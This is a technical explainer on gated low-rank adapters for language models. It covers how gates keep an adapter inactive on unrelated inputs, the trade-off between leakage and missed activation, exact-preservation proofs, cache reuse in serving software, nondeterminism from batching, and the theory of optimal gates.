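# Gated low-rank adapters: keeping an added module inactive on unrelated inputs, and verifying that it stays so

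## What a gated adapter is and what "inactive" can mean

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (for "low-rank adaptation"), is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing language model, called the base model, behaves. The base model's own weights stay unchanged. A gate is a rule that controls whether, or how strongly, the adapter acts on a particular input. Developers combine the two when they want new behavior in some situations and the old behavior everywhere else. For example, a company might want its model to refuse more requests for weapons instructions while still answering questions about cooking and tax exactly as before. The weapons requests are then the targeted inputs, and everything else the deployed model receives is benign traffic.

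The claim that a model behaves "exactly as before" when its adapter is inactive can be literally true, true within some margin, or true only for the cases that someone tested. Which one holds depends on how the gate works and what its developers have checked.

### From one matrix to a gated layer

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Most of the computation consists of multiplying such vectors by weight matrices:

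y = Wh

Here h is the input vector, W is a weight matrix learned in training, and y is the output vector.

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the entries of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained an addition to it instead:

y = Wh + BAh = (W + BA)h

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. A compresses the k numbers in h to r numbers, and B expands those to d. The adapter therefore has r(d + k) trainable numbers, compared with dk numbers in W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, the adapter has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in W. Hu and colleagues set every entry of B to zero at the start of training, so the adapted model at first behaves just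 like the base model.

After training, a developer can either merge the adapter into W or keep it separate. Merging means adding BA to W once, storing the sum, and using it as an ordinary matrix. This adds no time per request, and subtracting BA later recovers W, apart from rounding error. Keeping the adapter separate means computing Wh and BAh for each token and adding them. This is a little slower, but it lets one server apply different adapters to different requests.

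The two arrangements compute the same function, so an unmerged adapter changes the model's behavior as much as a merged one. What unmerging provides is a separate term that something else can scale. A gate does the scaling:

y = Wh + g(x)BAh

The x in g(x) stands for whatever the gate depends on, such as the prompt, the answer so far or a label that the calling program supplies. A hard gate sets g to 0 or 1, while a soft gate can set it to any value in between. An ordinary LoRA is the case where g is always 1.

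A small example shows the effect of g. Let h = (1, 2), let W have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1.4), let A be the single row (1, 1), and let B be the single column (−1, 1). (Factoring saves nothing at this size, since A and B together hold as many numbers as W.) Then Wh = (3, 2.8), Ah = 3, and BAh = (−3, 3). Suppose the two entries of the output are the model's scores for two candidate next words, and the model picks the word with the higher score.

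| g | Added by the adapter | y | Word picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, 2.8) | first |
| 0.05 | (−0.15, 0.15) | (2.85, 2.95) | second |
| 1 | (−3, 3) | (0, 5.8) | second |

A gate that is only 5% open changed the chosen word because the base model's two scores were close. If the scores had been 3 and 1, the same gate would not have changed the choice. A real model also uses each chosen word to compute the next ones, so one changed word can change the rest of the answer.

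The value 0.05 is realistic. *Learning When to Adapt* (Zindari, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts its soft gates at about that level in its larger experiments. After training on mathematics, an adapter's gates averaged between 0.13 and 0.23 on general text, depending on layer depth. The gates use a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that approaches 0 without reaching it, so in theory they never close completely.

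### Uses that call for an inactive adapter

Safety is the most obvious use. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a soft gate that computes one number from the model's hidden states on the prompt and scales a safety adapter by it for the whole answer. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard gate that checks again at every token, so the adapter turns on when an answer begins to drift toward harmful content and turns off some steps after the danger has passed. In its tests on one model, running the same safety adapter all the time cut the average score on three general image-and-text benchmarks from 67.85 to 60.44, while the average with the gate was 67.64.

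Developers also use adapters to correct facts. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate adapter for each edit and activates it when a query's hidden state is close enough to a stored one. Its stated goal is for the edited model's output to equal the base model's on every unedited input.

Unlearning, or making a model stop producing particular private, copyrighted or dangerous material, has the same structure. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how closely a prompt resembles the material to be forgotten and loads the adapter in proportion. Gating helps because an ungated adapter can affect unrelated outputs. *UnGuide* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025) points out that one meant to erase cats from an image generator can also alter its pictures of dogs.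 *MLUBench* (2026) describes a cruder method that works even when the adapter is merged into the model. It keeps two copies of the model, merges the adapter into one, and sends every prompt that does not need the adapter to the other, which requires enough memory for a second model.

An adapter can also stand in for a document. The Doc-to-LoRA system converts a document into an adapter, so that a model can answer questions about the document without rereading it. When a user has several documents, the system adds all their adapters together. Derehag (2026) observes in *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* that an adapter can then affect requests unrelated to its document.

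Finally, adapters can give a model a new kind of input. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes LoRAs that add vision and speech to a language model and are intended to preserve its text ability. *Fusion Embedding*, by Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), adds audio to a model that turns text, images and video into vectors for search. Its adapters are small two-matrix networks with a nonlinear step between the matrices, so they are not strictly LoRAs, but the gating problem is the same. A gate can also depend on position alone. In *Activated LoRA*, by Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), the adapter acts only on tokens after the point where it is invoked, and all earlier internal states match the base model's.

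### Leakage and missed activation

A gate can fail by letting the adapter have any effect on benign traffic (leakage) or by staying closed on a targeted input (a missed activation). *CLEAR* lists both among its limitations: harmless prompts may trigger needless intervention, and unsafe prompts with low gate scores may bypass the safety adapter.

The consequences of missed activation and leakage differ a good deal between uses. A safety adapter that fails to activate may allow a harmful answer, while leakage may cause a needless refusal or a worse answer to an arithmetic problem. For the audio adapters of Tonmoy and colleagues, leakage would be the more serious error, because new queries would no longer properly match image vectors already stored using the base model. Anyone who had indexed millions of images would have to process them all again.

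Many gates compute a score for the input and open when it passes a threshold. Suppose the gate opens above the threshold, and a developer raises it. Some open gates will close and no closed gate will open. Benign inputs that used to trigger the adapter may stop doing so, which reduces leakage, but some targeted inputs will drop out as well. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. (Where the score is a distance, as in the fact-editing system of Luo and colleagues, the directions swap.)

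*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) reports this pattern for a detector of unsafe image-and-text requests. Higher thresholds produced fewer refusals of safe requests but let more unsafe ones through. Three of the four kinds of unsafe request were fairly easy to tell from safe ones across a range of thresholds, but the fourth was not. Raising the threshold therefore mostly reduced false refusals at the expense of missing more requests of the fourth kind.

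Ma and colleagues varied the threshold of their safety gate and measured the average score on five benchmarks, four of safety and one of general ability. At a threshold of 0, where the gate is in effect always open, the average was 1.17 points below the base model's. It was 0.45 points below at 0.7, 1.46 points above at 0.8, and 0.89 points above at 0.9. They attribute this pattern to too much intervention at low thresholds and missed corrections at high ones. That is plausible, but a single average cannot separate the two errors. They also chose 0.8 using benchmarks that appear again in their main results, which probably makes that setting look somewhat better than it is.

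A developer needs a score that separates the two groups better to reduce both errors at once. In *CLEAR*, the gate on a 0.5-billion-parameter model ranked a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one about 78% of the time, compared with 96% on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. A soft gate has the same trade-off even without a threshold, because lowering its values on all inputs also weakens the adapter on targeted ones.

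### Three strengths of promise

A developer who calls an adapter "inactive" on benign traffic may mean that the adapter never runs there, that its effect stays below a stated limit, or that it rarely acted in a test. These claims need quite different evidence.

The first promise, called exact preservation, is that the model performs the same operations on the same weights as it would if the adapter did not exist. Tonmoy and colleagues make this promise for any input that contains no audio. At each layer, their code returns the base model's output before any adapter arithmetic takes place. Their evidence is this code path and a check that training left every base weight unchanged. They confirm the result by comparing outputs bit by bit, a kind of test discussed in the next section.

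This promise does not cover sequences that mix audio and text, because the adapters then act on the text tokens too. Tonmoy and colleagues also do not claim identical bits on different hardware, since two chips may round the same sum differently.

When a learned detector controls a hard gate, as in Ma and colleagues' system, the design guarantees that the next-token probabilities are those of the base model, given the text so far, while the gate is closed. It does not guarantee that the gate stays closed on benign requests. That depends on the detector, and only measurement can show how often it happens. If the gate opens by mistake, the text written with the adapter active remains in the context after the gate closes and continues to influence what the base model writes.

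The second promise allows the adapter to run but limits what it can do. For a single layer the limit is easy to write down:

size of the change ≤ g · ‖BA‖ · ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the incoming vector, and ‖BA‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix BA can stretch any vector. In the example above, ‖BA‖ is 2 and ‖h‖ is about 2.24, so a gate at 0.05 can move the output by at most 0.22. The actual movement was 0.21. A shift of 0.22 can change the gap between the two scores by at most 0.32. The base model's gap was only 0.2, so the bound does not rule out a different word. If the scores had been 3 and 1, the gap would have been 2, and the bound would have ruled it out.

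To guarantee this for a whole model, a developer needs an upper bound on g that holds for every benign input, the stretch factor of every adapted matrix, a limit on the size of the hidden states, and an account of how a small change grows as it passes through later layers. The bound on g is hard to establish because a learned gate that stays low on ten thousand test prompts may still be high on the next one. Training can encourage small effects without guaranteeing them. For example, *CLEAR* penalizes the size of the adapter's update, but this doesn't establish a bound.

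The third promise is statistical and rests on a test in which the adapter seldom acted on benign inputs. The test needs a sample that resembles real traffic, a definition of what counts as acting, and enough cases, since even a sample with no activations can't rule out a low leakage rate, and a smaller sample rules out less. The leakage rate is the share of benign inputs on which the adapter acts. Ma and colleagues reported a different figure, the share of activations that were false alarms. They examined the first activation in each response, on tests rich in dangerous requests, and judged between 3.87% and 7.95% of these activations to be false alarms, depending on the model and benchmark. The leakage rate can't be calculated from such a figure alone. Sixty false alarms among a thousand activations could come from a thousand benign requests, a leakage rate of 6%, or from a million, a rate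 of 0.006%.

A narrow definition of acting can also hide much of an adapter's effect. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the system in *CLEAR* raised refusals of safe but dangerous-sounding prompts from 2.8% to 4.8%, which might look like slight leakage if only refusals were counted. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge unrelated to safety, fell from 66.76 to 63.62, below the 64.18 that the same kind of adapter scored without a gate.

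Two other statements are often made in place of these promises, but neither supports any of them. One is that the base weights are frozen. A developer can therefore remove the adapter and recover the old model, but freezing the weights doesn't show how the model behaves while the adapter is attached. Zindari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on sentence-classification tasks and then tested how well it still predicted missing words in ordinary text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words among which the model's prediction is split. It rose from about 6.4 in the original model to between 30 and 100 with ordinary LoRA and a close variant, even though the original weights stayed frozen. The same update applied to every input, and they prove for a simple linear model that any such fixed update must compromise between the new task and the old behavior.

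The other statement is that the adapter is separate. An adapter stored separately can still run. Tonmoy and colleagues note that an unmerged LoRA preserves the base parameters but still executes on text. In Derehag's experiments, each document had its own adapter, and only one document in each set contained the answer. In one test, every adapter acted in the first eight layers, and the irrelevant ones were then switched off. Answers were scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer. The score was 0.611 with eight documents loaded and 0.111 with sixteen.

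## Gates switched by the caller or the type of input

The simplest gates depend on the caller's instructions or the type of input, regardless of what the request means. The calling program can name an adapter, a fixed string of tokens can mark where the adapter starts, or the presence of audio can turn on an audio adapter. These gates can't mistake a question about cooking for one about weapons because they don't classify requests by topic. This makes it possible to keep the base model's outputs exactly the same when the adapter is off, although several common features of serving software can still change them.

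### Choosing an adapter for each request

In vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, the gate is a name lookup. As vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains, an operator can load one base model and register any number of adapters under names such as "sql-lora". A request uses an adapter only if it gives that adapter's name in its model field, and requests that give the base model's name run without one. The server processes both kinds of request in parallel using a single copy of the base weights.

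The operator can also link an adapter to a type of input, so that vLLM applies it automatically and callers don't have to request it each time. This is useful for models such as Granite Speech and Phi-4-multimodal, which come with adapters that should run whenever a request contains speech or images. But vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt. If a request contains two input types and each has its own adapter, vLLM applies neither. Developers can predict exactly when this missed activation will happen because it follows from a written rule.

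In both cases the choice applies to the whole request. This is inconvenient in a long conversation where the base model handles most steps and an adapter is needed for only one, such as rating how confident the base model should be in its last answer.

### Activated LoRA

Switching to an adapter mid-conversation is inconvenient because of attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier ones. For every token, the model multiplies the hidden state h by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the results to weight an average of their values. Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the server stores these in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. An ordinary LoRA on these matrices changes the keys and values of every token in the conversation,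 so when the caller switches to the adapter, the server has to discard the cache and process the whole text again.

Activated LoRA, the method of Greenewald and colleagues, avoids this by making the gate depend on position. Let t be the position where the adapter starts. For each token i before t, the model uses the base weights:

qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K hᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V hᵢ

From t onward, it uses the adapted ones:

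qᵢ = (W_Q + Δ_Q) hᵢ,  kᵢ = (W_K + Δ_K) hᵢ,  vᵢ = (W_V + Δ_V) hᵢ

Each Δ is a low-rank product, like BA in the previous section. The gate g is 0 for every token before t and 1 for every token after.

An invocation sequence, a short string of tokens chosen before training, marks the starting point. The calling program usually appends it to the prompt. For the confidence-rating adapter, the sequence is four tokens long and opens a new conversation turn for a speaker called "certainty". The adapted weights take effect one token after the sequence begins, so the adapter can process a few tokens before it has to produce an answer.

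Greenewald and colleagues prove, layer by layer, that every internal state before t is identical to the base model's. At the first layer, the tokens before t have the same input vectors and weights in both models, so their queries, keys and values are the same. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the attention results also match. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so the second layer receives identical inputs for these tokens, and the same reasoning applies to it and every later layer. The proof would fail if tokens could attend to later ones, because the adapted tokens after t would then change the states of the tokens before it.

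The adapter can therefore start from the base model's cache, and several adapters can share that cache. With T tokens in the cache and n new ones, the work to produce the adapter's first token grows as T × n, compared with (T + n)² for an ordinary LoRA.

The base model should not reuse the cache entries for tokens the adapter writes. Suppose the base model handles tokens 1 to 300, the confidence adapter handles 301 to 310, and the base model resumes at 311. The cache entries for tokens 301 to 310 come from the adapted weights. If the server kept them, token 311 would attend to keys and values that the base model would never have produced, and the adapter would affect the base model's answer even though its gate had closed. The server must therefore run those ten tokens through the base model and store fresh entries, which puts the base model in the state it would have reached if a user had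 typed them. Greenewald and colleagues regard the extra work as minor, because these outputs tend to be short and reading a token takes much less time than generating one.

An ordinary LoRA can change the keys and values of the context so that the information it needs is easier to find later. An activated LoRA leaves the earlier tokens alone and must use the keys and values the base model computed for them. Greenewald and colleagues found that it sometimes needs a higher rank to do well. Across seven tasks and four models, the median difference in accuracy between the two methods was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favor of ordinary LoRA. But individual results varied widely. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the activated version scored 35% on a Hindi sentence-rewriting task where the ordinary one scored 86%, and 89% on a question-writing task where the ordinary one scored 52%. These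 results are good evidence that neither method is better in general, but a developer can't infer much from them about a particular adapter.

IBM, where most of these researchers work, has built products on the idea. IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes libraries of adapters that an application can call like functions, while the base model stays unchanged. IBM's *Granite Switch 4.1 3B Preview* (2026) packs twelve adapters into a single model file and activates them with control tokens in the prompt. The proposition may not cover every adapter in such a file, because IBM's tool for assembling these models gives priority to activated LoRAs but can also embed ordinary ones, which change the states of earlier tokens.

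### Keeping the stored results apart

The proof assumes that the server never gives the base model a cache entry that the adapter made. Servers reuse cache entries between requests as well as within them, since thousands of requests may begin with the same instructions. But the same text has different keys and values under the base model and under each adapter, so the server has to track which one made each entry.

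vLLM divides the cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and gives every full block a label. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* lists what goes into the label: the tokens in the block, the label of the block before it, and anything else needed to make the block unique, such as the adapter's ID. Because each label includes the previous one, it depends on the entire text up to that point. When a new request arrives, the server computes the labels for its text and reuses any stored blocks that match. A base-model request has no adapter ID, so it can't match a block that an adapter produced.

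This scheme is safe for ordinary LoRAs, but it loses the main advantage of activated ones because it also separates blocks whose contents are identical. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) modifies vLLM so that only blocks containing tokens from the activation point onward carry an adapter ID. Suppose blocks hold four tokens and the adapter starts at token 11. The base model and the adapter can then share the blocks for tokens 1–4 and 5–8, whichever of them computed those blocks. The block for tokens 9–12 has to carry the adapter's ID, because two of its four entries come from the adapted weights.

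With a 1,024-token prompt, the adapter step found 84% of what it needed in the cache, while an ordinary LoRA found none. At 65,000 tokens, it finished up to 58 times faster. These measurements used random adapter weights and random prompts, so they don't show how good the answers are.

A label is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, so two different blocks could in principle get the same one. The server would then reuse the wrong entries without any error message. Since version 0.11, vLLM has by default used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash for which nobody knows how to produce such a collision. It still offers a faster hash with weaker protection, with a warning that a collision could leak private information between customers. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a serving program built for reproducible output, uses hashes only to find candidate blocks. Before reusing a block,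 it compares the tokens themselves, their position in the text and the preceding block.

### Adapters that run for only one type of input

An adapter for audio has no reason to run on text. Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, used this to get a very direct proof of exact preservation. They attached an adapter to each of the 28 layers of their search model through a hook, a function that runs after the layer and can replace its output. The hook first checks the gate. If the gate is closed, the hook returns the layer's output at once. If the gate is open, it computes the adapter's contribution and adds it:

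h ← h + A(h) if the gate is open
h ← h if the gate is closed

Their proof relies on the hooks being the only addition to the base model. With every gate closed, each hook returns before any adapter operation, so the model performs the base model's operations on the same weights and in the same order, and must produce the same output. The proof doesn't depend on the adapter's weights, so it still holds after further training. Methods that rely on setting new weights to zero at the start, as LoRA does with B, match the base model only until training begins.

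Tonmoy and colleagues deliberately promise that the adapter "never executes" rather than that it "adds zero". Mathematically, h + 0 × A(h) equals h, but a computer evaluating it still has to calculate A(h). If that calculation overflows to infinity, multiplying it by zero gives "not a number", and the base model's value is lost. The extra operations may also lead the software to organize the surrounding arithmetic differently, which can change how results are rounded. Returning early, before A(h) is calculated, avoids both risks.

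Li and colleagues' server shows that the distinction matters in practice. When the cache doesn't reach all the way to the activation point, their code computes both the base output and the adapted output for every token it processes, and then combines them:

output = m × (base output) + (1 − m) × (adapted output)

Here m is 1 before the activation point and 0 after it. The adapter still runs on the earlier tokens, but its result is multiplied by zero, which leaves the base output unchanged as long as all the numbers are finite. This guarantee is weaker than the early return's because it depends on the adapter's values.

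Tonmoy and colleagues later added a second set of adapters, for thermal images, and proved that when exactly one gate is open, the output is the same as if the other set had never been installed. They checked this by loading both sets together, running one input of each type, and recording the largest difference anywhere in the output.

| Input | Gate open | Compared with | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
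| Text | none | base model | 0 |
| Ordinary image | none | base model | 0 |
| Video | none | base model | 0 |
| Audio | audio | model with audio adapters only | 0 |
| Thermal image | thermal | model with thermal adapters only | 0 |
| Thermal image (control) | thermal | base model | 0.10 |

The zeros are exact, with no tolerance for small differences. A broken adapter that never did anything would also produce zeros, but the difference of 0.10 in the last row rules that out. One input per type would be very weak evidence on its own. However, the proof already covers all inputs, and the test checks whether the released code does what the proof assumes. A mistake in the hook would probably show up on the first input. In a separate test on the released audio model, Tonmoy and colleagues compared outputs with the hooks attached and removed, and again found no difference for text or images.

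The thermal adapters also show a limit of gating by input type. A thermal camera records one brightness value per pixel, and the software copies it into the red, green and blue channels that the base model expects. The result has the same format as an ordinary gray photograph. No test of the image data could reliably tell the two apart, so to use the thermal adapters, a program calls a function for thermal images, which opens the gate and closes it afterward.

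Tonmoy and colleagues say their method needs no task labels or routing information. That is fair for audio, which arrives as its own kind of token, but hard to accept for thermal images, because the caller supplies a label by choosing which function to call. The code raises an error if someone tries to process text or an ordinary image while the audio gate is open, but the released version has no such check for the thermal gate.

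### What breaks exactness

Merging the adapter into W removes the gate, and subtracting BA later does not restore W exactly because of rounding error. Many models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps about eight binary digits of precision. If a weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.003, the sum rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996. Keeping an untouched copy of W avoids this error.

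Reusing the wrong cached results can let the adapter affect the output even when its gate is closed, as in the example of tokens 301 to 310. This could happen with thermal images. vLLM distinguishes cached images by a fingerprint of their contents, but a gray picture has the same fingerprint whether the caller submits it as a thermal image or an ordinary one. Only the adapter's ID would distinguish the two sets of cached results.

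A gate can also be in the wrong state when the software repeats a computation. To save memory during training, many developers discard intermediate results and recompute them when calculating the weight updates. If the gate was open the first time but has since closed, the recomputation omits the adapter and the updates are wrong, though there may be no error message. Tonmoy and colleagues hold the gate open through both passes and include a test for this failure, which damages the adapter rather than the base model's outputs. The opposite mistake, leaving the gate open while the model processes text, would be leakage, and the check described above guards against it. A server that drops and recomputes part of its cache must likewise restore the gate's original state for every token.

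A single input might open two gates at once, such as the audio and thermal gates, and both adapters would then add to the same hidden states. Tonmoy and colleagues neither trained for this case nor tested it, and their second proposition excludes it. vLLM's rule for mixed input types avoids the problem by applying no adapter. In llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, Gabe Goodhart of IBM limited each conversation to one activated LoRA, partly because it was unclear whether one such adapter could reuse cache entries computed under another. Greenewald and colleagues' proposition implies that it can for tokens that precede both activation points, because both adapters match the base model there. The proposition does not guarantee this for later tokens.

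### Batches, kernels and hardware

Even without an adapter, a base model on a busy server often gives different outputs for the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model adds long lists of numbers at every layer. The programs that do this on a graphics chip, called kernels, divide the work differently depending on how much there is.

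The amount of work depends on other people's requests, because servers process requests in batches whose sizes vary with traffic. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison drew attention to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that identified this variation as the main reason identical requests get different answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about another serving program, gives the same explanation. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token, it got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge.

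This complicates any claim that a gated model is identical to its base. Tonmoy and colleagues limit their claim of identical bits to a fixed setup, with the same weights, number format, kernels and batch. An operator who starts offering an adapter may break the batch condition without noticing, because requests for the adapter share batches with requests for the base model. The new traffic can slightly alter the base model's answers even though the adapter never runs on them. A developer testing a gate by exact equality should first compare the base model with itself under the same conditions. If those outputs differ, a difference with the adapter attached is not evidence that the gate failed.

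One remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional mode, still in beta, that uses such kernels and also fixes the order of additions inside LoRA adapters. The mode slows inference. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required reproducible output forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. To reduce the slowdown, *CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping the fast kernels and having the server control the batch's shape. This works because most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided the shape stays the same.

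A batch-invariant mode does not guarantee that a server is deterministic. Qin and colleagues define a deterministic server as one that produces the same scores, bit for bit, whenever it receives the same prompt with the same random state, no matter how it schedules the work. They tested existing systems by changing one aspect of the scheduling at a time. vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B, with one common attention kernel, its scores matched in only 193 of the 296 comparisons in which the batch changed. One cause was that the kernel chose its method partly by an upper limit on text length that it computed for the whole batch.

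On the same model and kernel, only 5 of 384 comparisons matched when one run generated tokens one at a time and the other processed the same tokens all at once. This matters for Activated LoRA because an adapter that takes over after the base model's answer uses cache entries that the base model made while generating, whereas a fresh run would make them by processing the answer all at once. The proposition of Greenewald and colleagues still holds mathematically, since both routes compute the same function, but on a server like this one the stored numbers would often differ in their last digits.

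Qin and colleagues' own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they support it with machine-checked proofs. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than vLLM's default mode. The guarantee applies to one fixed configuration and doesn't cover different chips, compilers or number formats. Differences between chips can also trigger deliberately hidden behavior, which is a danger with adapters from other people. The definition also assumes a single set of model weights, so for a server that switches adapters, it would need to treat the choice of adapter and the activation point as part of the request.

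### Who decides to activate

These guarantees describe what the model computes for a given gate setting, but they don't ensure that the setting is right. A wrong setting produces no error message. If a program sends a thermal image to the function for ordinary images, the model runs exactly as the base model would and performs poorly. In Tonmoy and colleagues' tests, the base model placed the correct caption among its top ten for 22% of thermal images, compared with about 78% when the adapters were active. If a program sends an ordinary photograph to the thermal function, the adapters change a vector that should have stayed the same.

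The caller also has to trust that an adapter's name still refers to the same weights. vLLM lets an operator replace the weights while keeping the name, which is useful during training, but a program that requests "my-adapter" on two successive days could get two different models. vLLM's documentation warns against enabling runtime adapter loading in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

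A safety adapter has a more basic problem, because the caller can choose not to use it. If a company registers its refusal adapter under one name and leaves the base model available under another, someone who wants weapons instructions can send the request to the base model. The gate stays closed and exact preservation holds, but the user gets whatever the base model would have said. The company could close this loophole by choosing the adapter itself, but its software would then have to decide which requests need it. Software can readily detect that an attachment is an audio file, but whether a typed question is dangerous depends on its meaning, which the gate would have to estimate.

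## Gates learned from the model's hidden states

A gate can estimate whether a request is dangerous from the base model's hidden states. These vectors already carry much of a prompt's meaning, because the model needs it to produce an answer, so a small network trained on examples can often compute a useful gate value from them. Even the best possible network would make some errors, since some benign inputs look just like dangerous ones. A simple case with one linear layer shows how small those errors can get, and how much worse an adapter does without a gate.

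### The best fixed update

Zindari and colleagues consider a layer that receives targeted and benign inputs in equal numbers. For a targeted input x, the correct output is (W + M)x, where M is the change the developer wants. For a benign input, it is Wx. An ungated adapter adds one fixed matrix, Δ, to W for every input. Its average squared error is

L(Δ) = ½ E_T‖(Δ − M)x‖² + ½ E_B‖Δx‖²

where E_T is an average over targeted inputs and E_B an average over benign ones. The first term measures how far the adapter falls short on targeted inputs, and the second measures leakage. The error is smallest where its derivative is zero:

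(Δ − M)S_T + ΔS_B = 0

S_T and S_B, the averages of xxᵀ over the two groups, describe how large the inputs are in each direction. If the two groups match in this respect, S_T = S_B = S and the equation becomes (2Δ − M)S = 0, which gives Δ = M/2.

The best fixed update therefore makes half the desired change on targeted inputs and the same half change on benign ones, where it should make none. Its error is a quarter of the average of ‖Mx‖². Leaving the adapter out or applying M in full would give an error of half that average. More training data doesn't help, because this calculation already assumes unlimited examples of both groups.

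The result depends on S_T and S_B being equal. If targeted inputs have components in directions where benign inputs have none, a fixed update can act on those directions alone. A later section describes adapters built this way.

### The best gate

Now let the correction depend on the input. For each x, the developer can choose the added vector v that minimizes

½ p_T(x)‖v − Mx‖² + ½ p_B(x)‖v‖²

where p_T(x) and p_B(x) say how common the value x is among targeted and benign inputs. Setting the derivative to zero gives p_T(x)(v − Mx) + p_B(x)v = 0, and so

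v = g(x)Mx, with g(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_B(x))

The best gate value is the probability that an input with this value is targeted. No other correction has a smaller average squared error.

Suppose x is a single number, targeted inputs follow a bell curve with mean +2, benign inputs follow one with mean −2, and both have variance 1. The logarithm of p_T(x)/p_B(x) is then −½(x − 2)² + ½(x + 2)² = 4x, so the gate is

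g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x)) = sigmoid(4x)

| x | Gate | Share of benign inputs at or above x |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.0003 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.003% |

With M = 1, the average squared error is 1.25 for the best fixed update and about 0.005 for this gate. The gate's remaining error comes from the overlap between the two curves, and a developer can reduce it only by giving the gate information beyond x.

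The result also depends on the equal split between targeted and benign inputs. If only one input in a thousand is targeted, the same calculation gives sigmoid(4x − 6.9), and the gate is half open at about x = 1.7 instead of x = 0. A gate trained on a balanced dataset will therefore open too readily on ordinary traffic if the developer cares equally about both kinds of error. A developer who considers a missed weapons request much worse than a needless refusal might want the gate to open that readily.

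### DISeL: a gate for each component

When the inputs are vectors and the two groups follow bell curves of the same shape, the best gate is still a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the input's entries plus a constant. Zindari and colleagues use this form in their method, DISeL, but give each adapter several gates. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r rank-one components, each made from one column of B, written bᵢ, and one row of A, written aᵢ. DISeL scales each component separately:

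y = Wh + Σᵢ gᵢ(h) bᵢ(aᵢ · h), with gᵢ(h) = sigmoid(wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

The gates are independent, so all of them can be low at once.

The theory assumes examples of both groups, but someone fine-tuning a model on mathematics usually has only mathematics, so training doesn't penalize a gate that opens on a cooking question. Zindari and colleagues address this by starting with the gates nearly closed. In their larger experiments, they set every cᵢ to −3, which gives a gate of about 0.05, and training opens a gate only where doing so reduces the error on the new task. Whether the gates stay low on other inputs depends on how the learned wᵢ generalize.

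Starting with the gates nearly closed can also slow learning, because the training signal that reaches a component is multiplied by its gate. In Zindari and colleagues' experiments on the older model RoBERTa, a starting constant of −7, which gives a gate of about 0.001, worked for the three tasks with large training sets. On the two tasks with small training sets (8,551 and 3,668 examples), the gates stayed so close to zero that the adapter learned too little. They had to raise the gates' learning rate tenfold for these two tasks, and in many runs they also used a less negative constant.

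With DISeL, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on mathematics scored about 60% on the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and averaged about 63.3% on 14 unrelated benchmarks, slightly below the base model. Ordinary LoRA did comparably well at low ranks, but at the highest ranks it lost 4 to 8% on the unrelated benchmarks. A Mistral model trained to write code scored above 70% on a coding test and stayed within a fraction of a point of its base model on other tests. RoBERTa's perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 6.4 to about 9. AdaLoRA, which prunes less useful components during training and has no input-dependent gate, did equally well on perplexity but learned much less than DISeL on the larger models.

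It is less clear that the gates produced these results by telling inputs apart. The table shows average gate values for the two larger adapters.

| Adapter | Text | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trained on mathematics | mathematics | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| | code | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| | general | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Mistral, trained on code | code | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
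| | mathematics | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| | general | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

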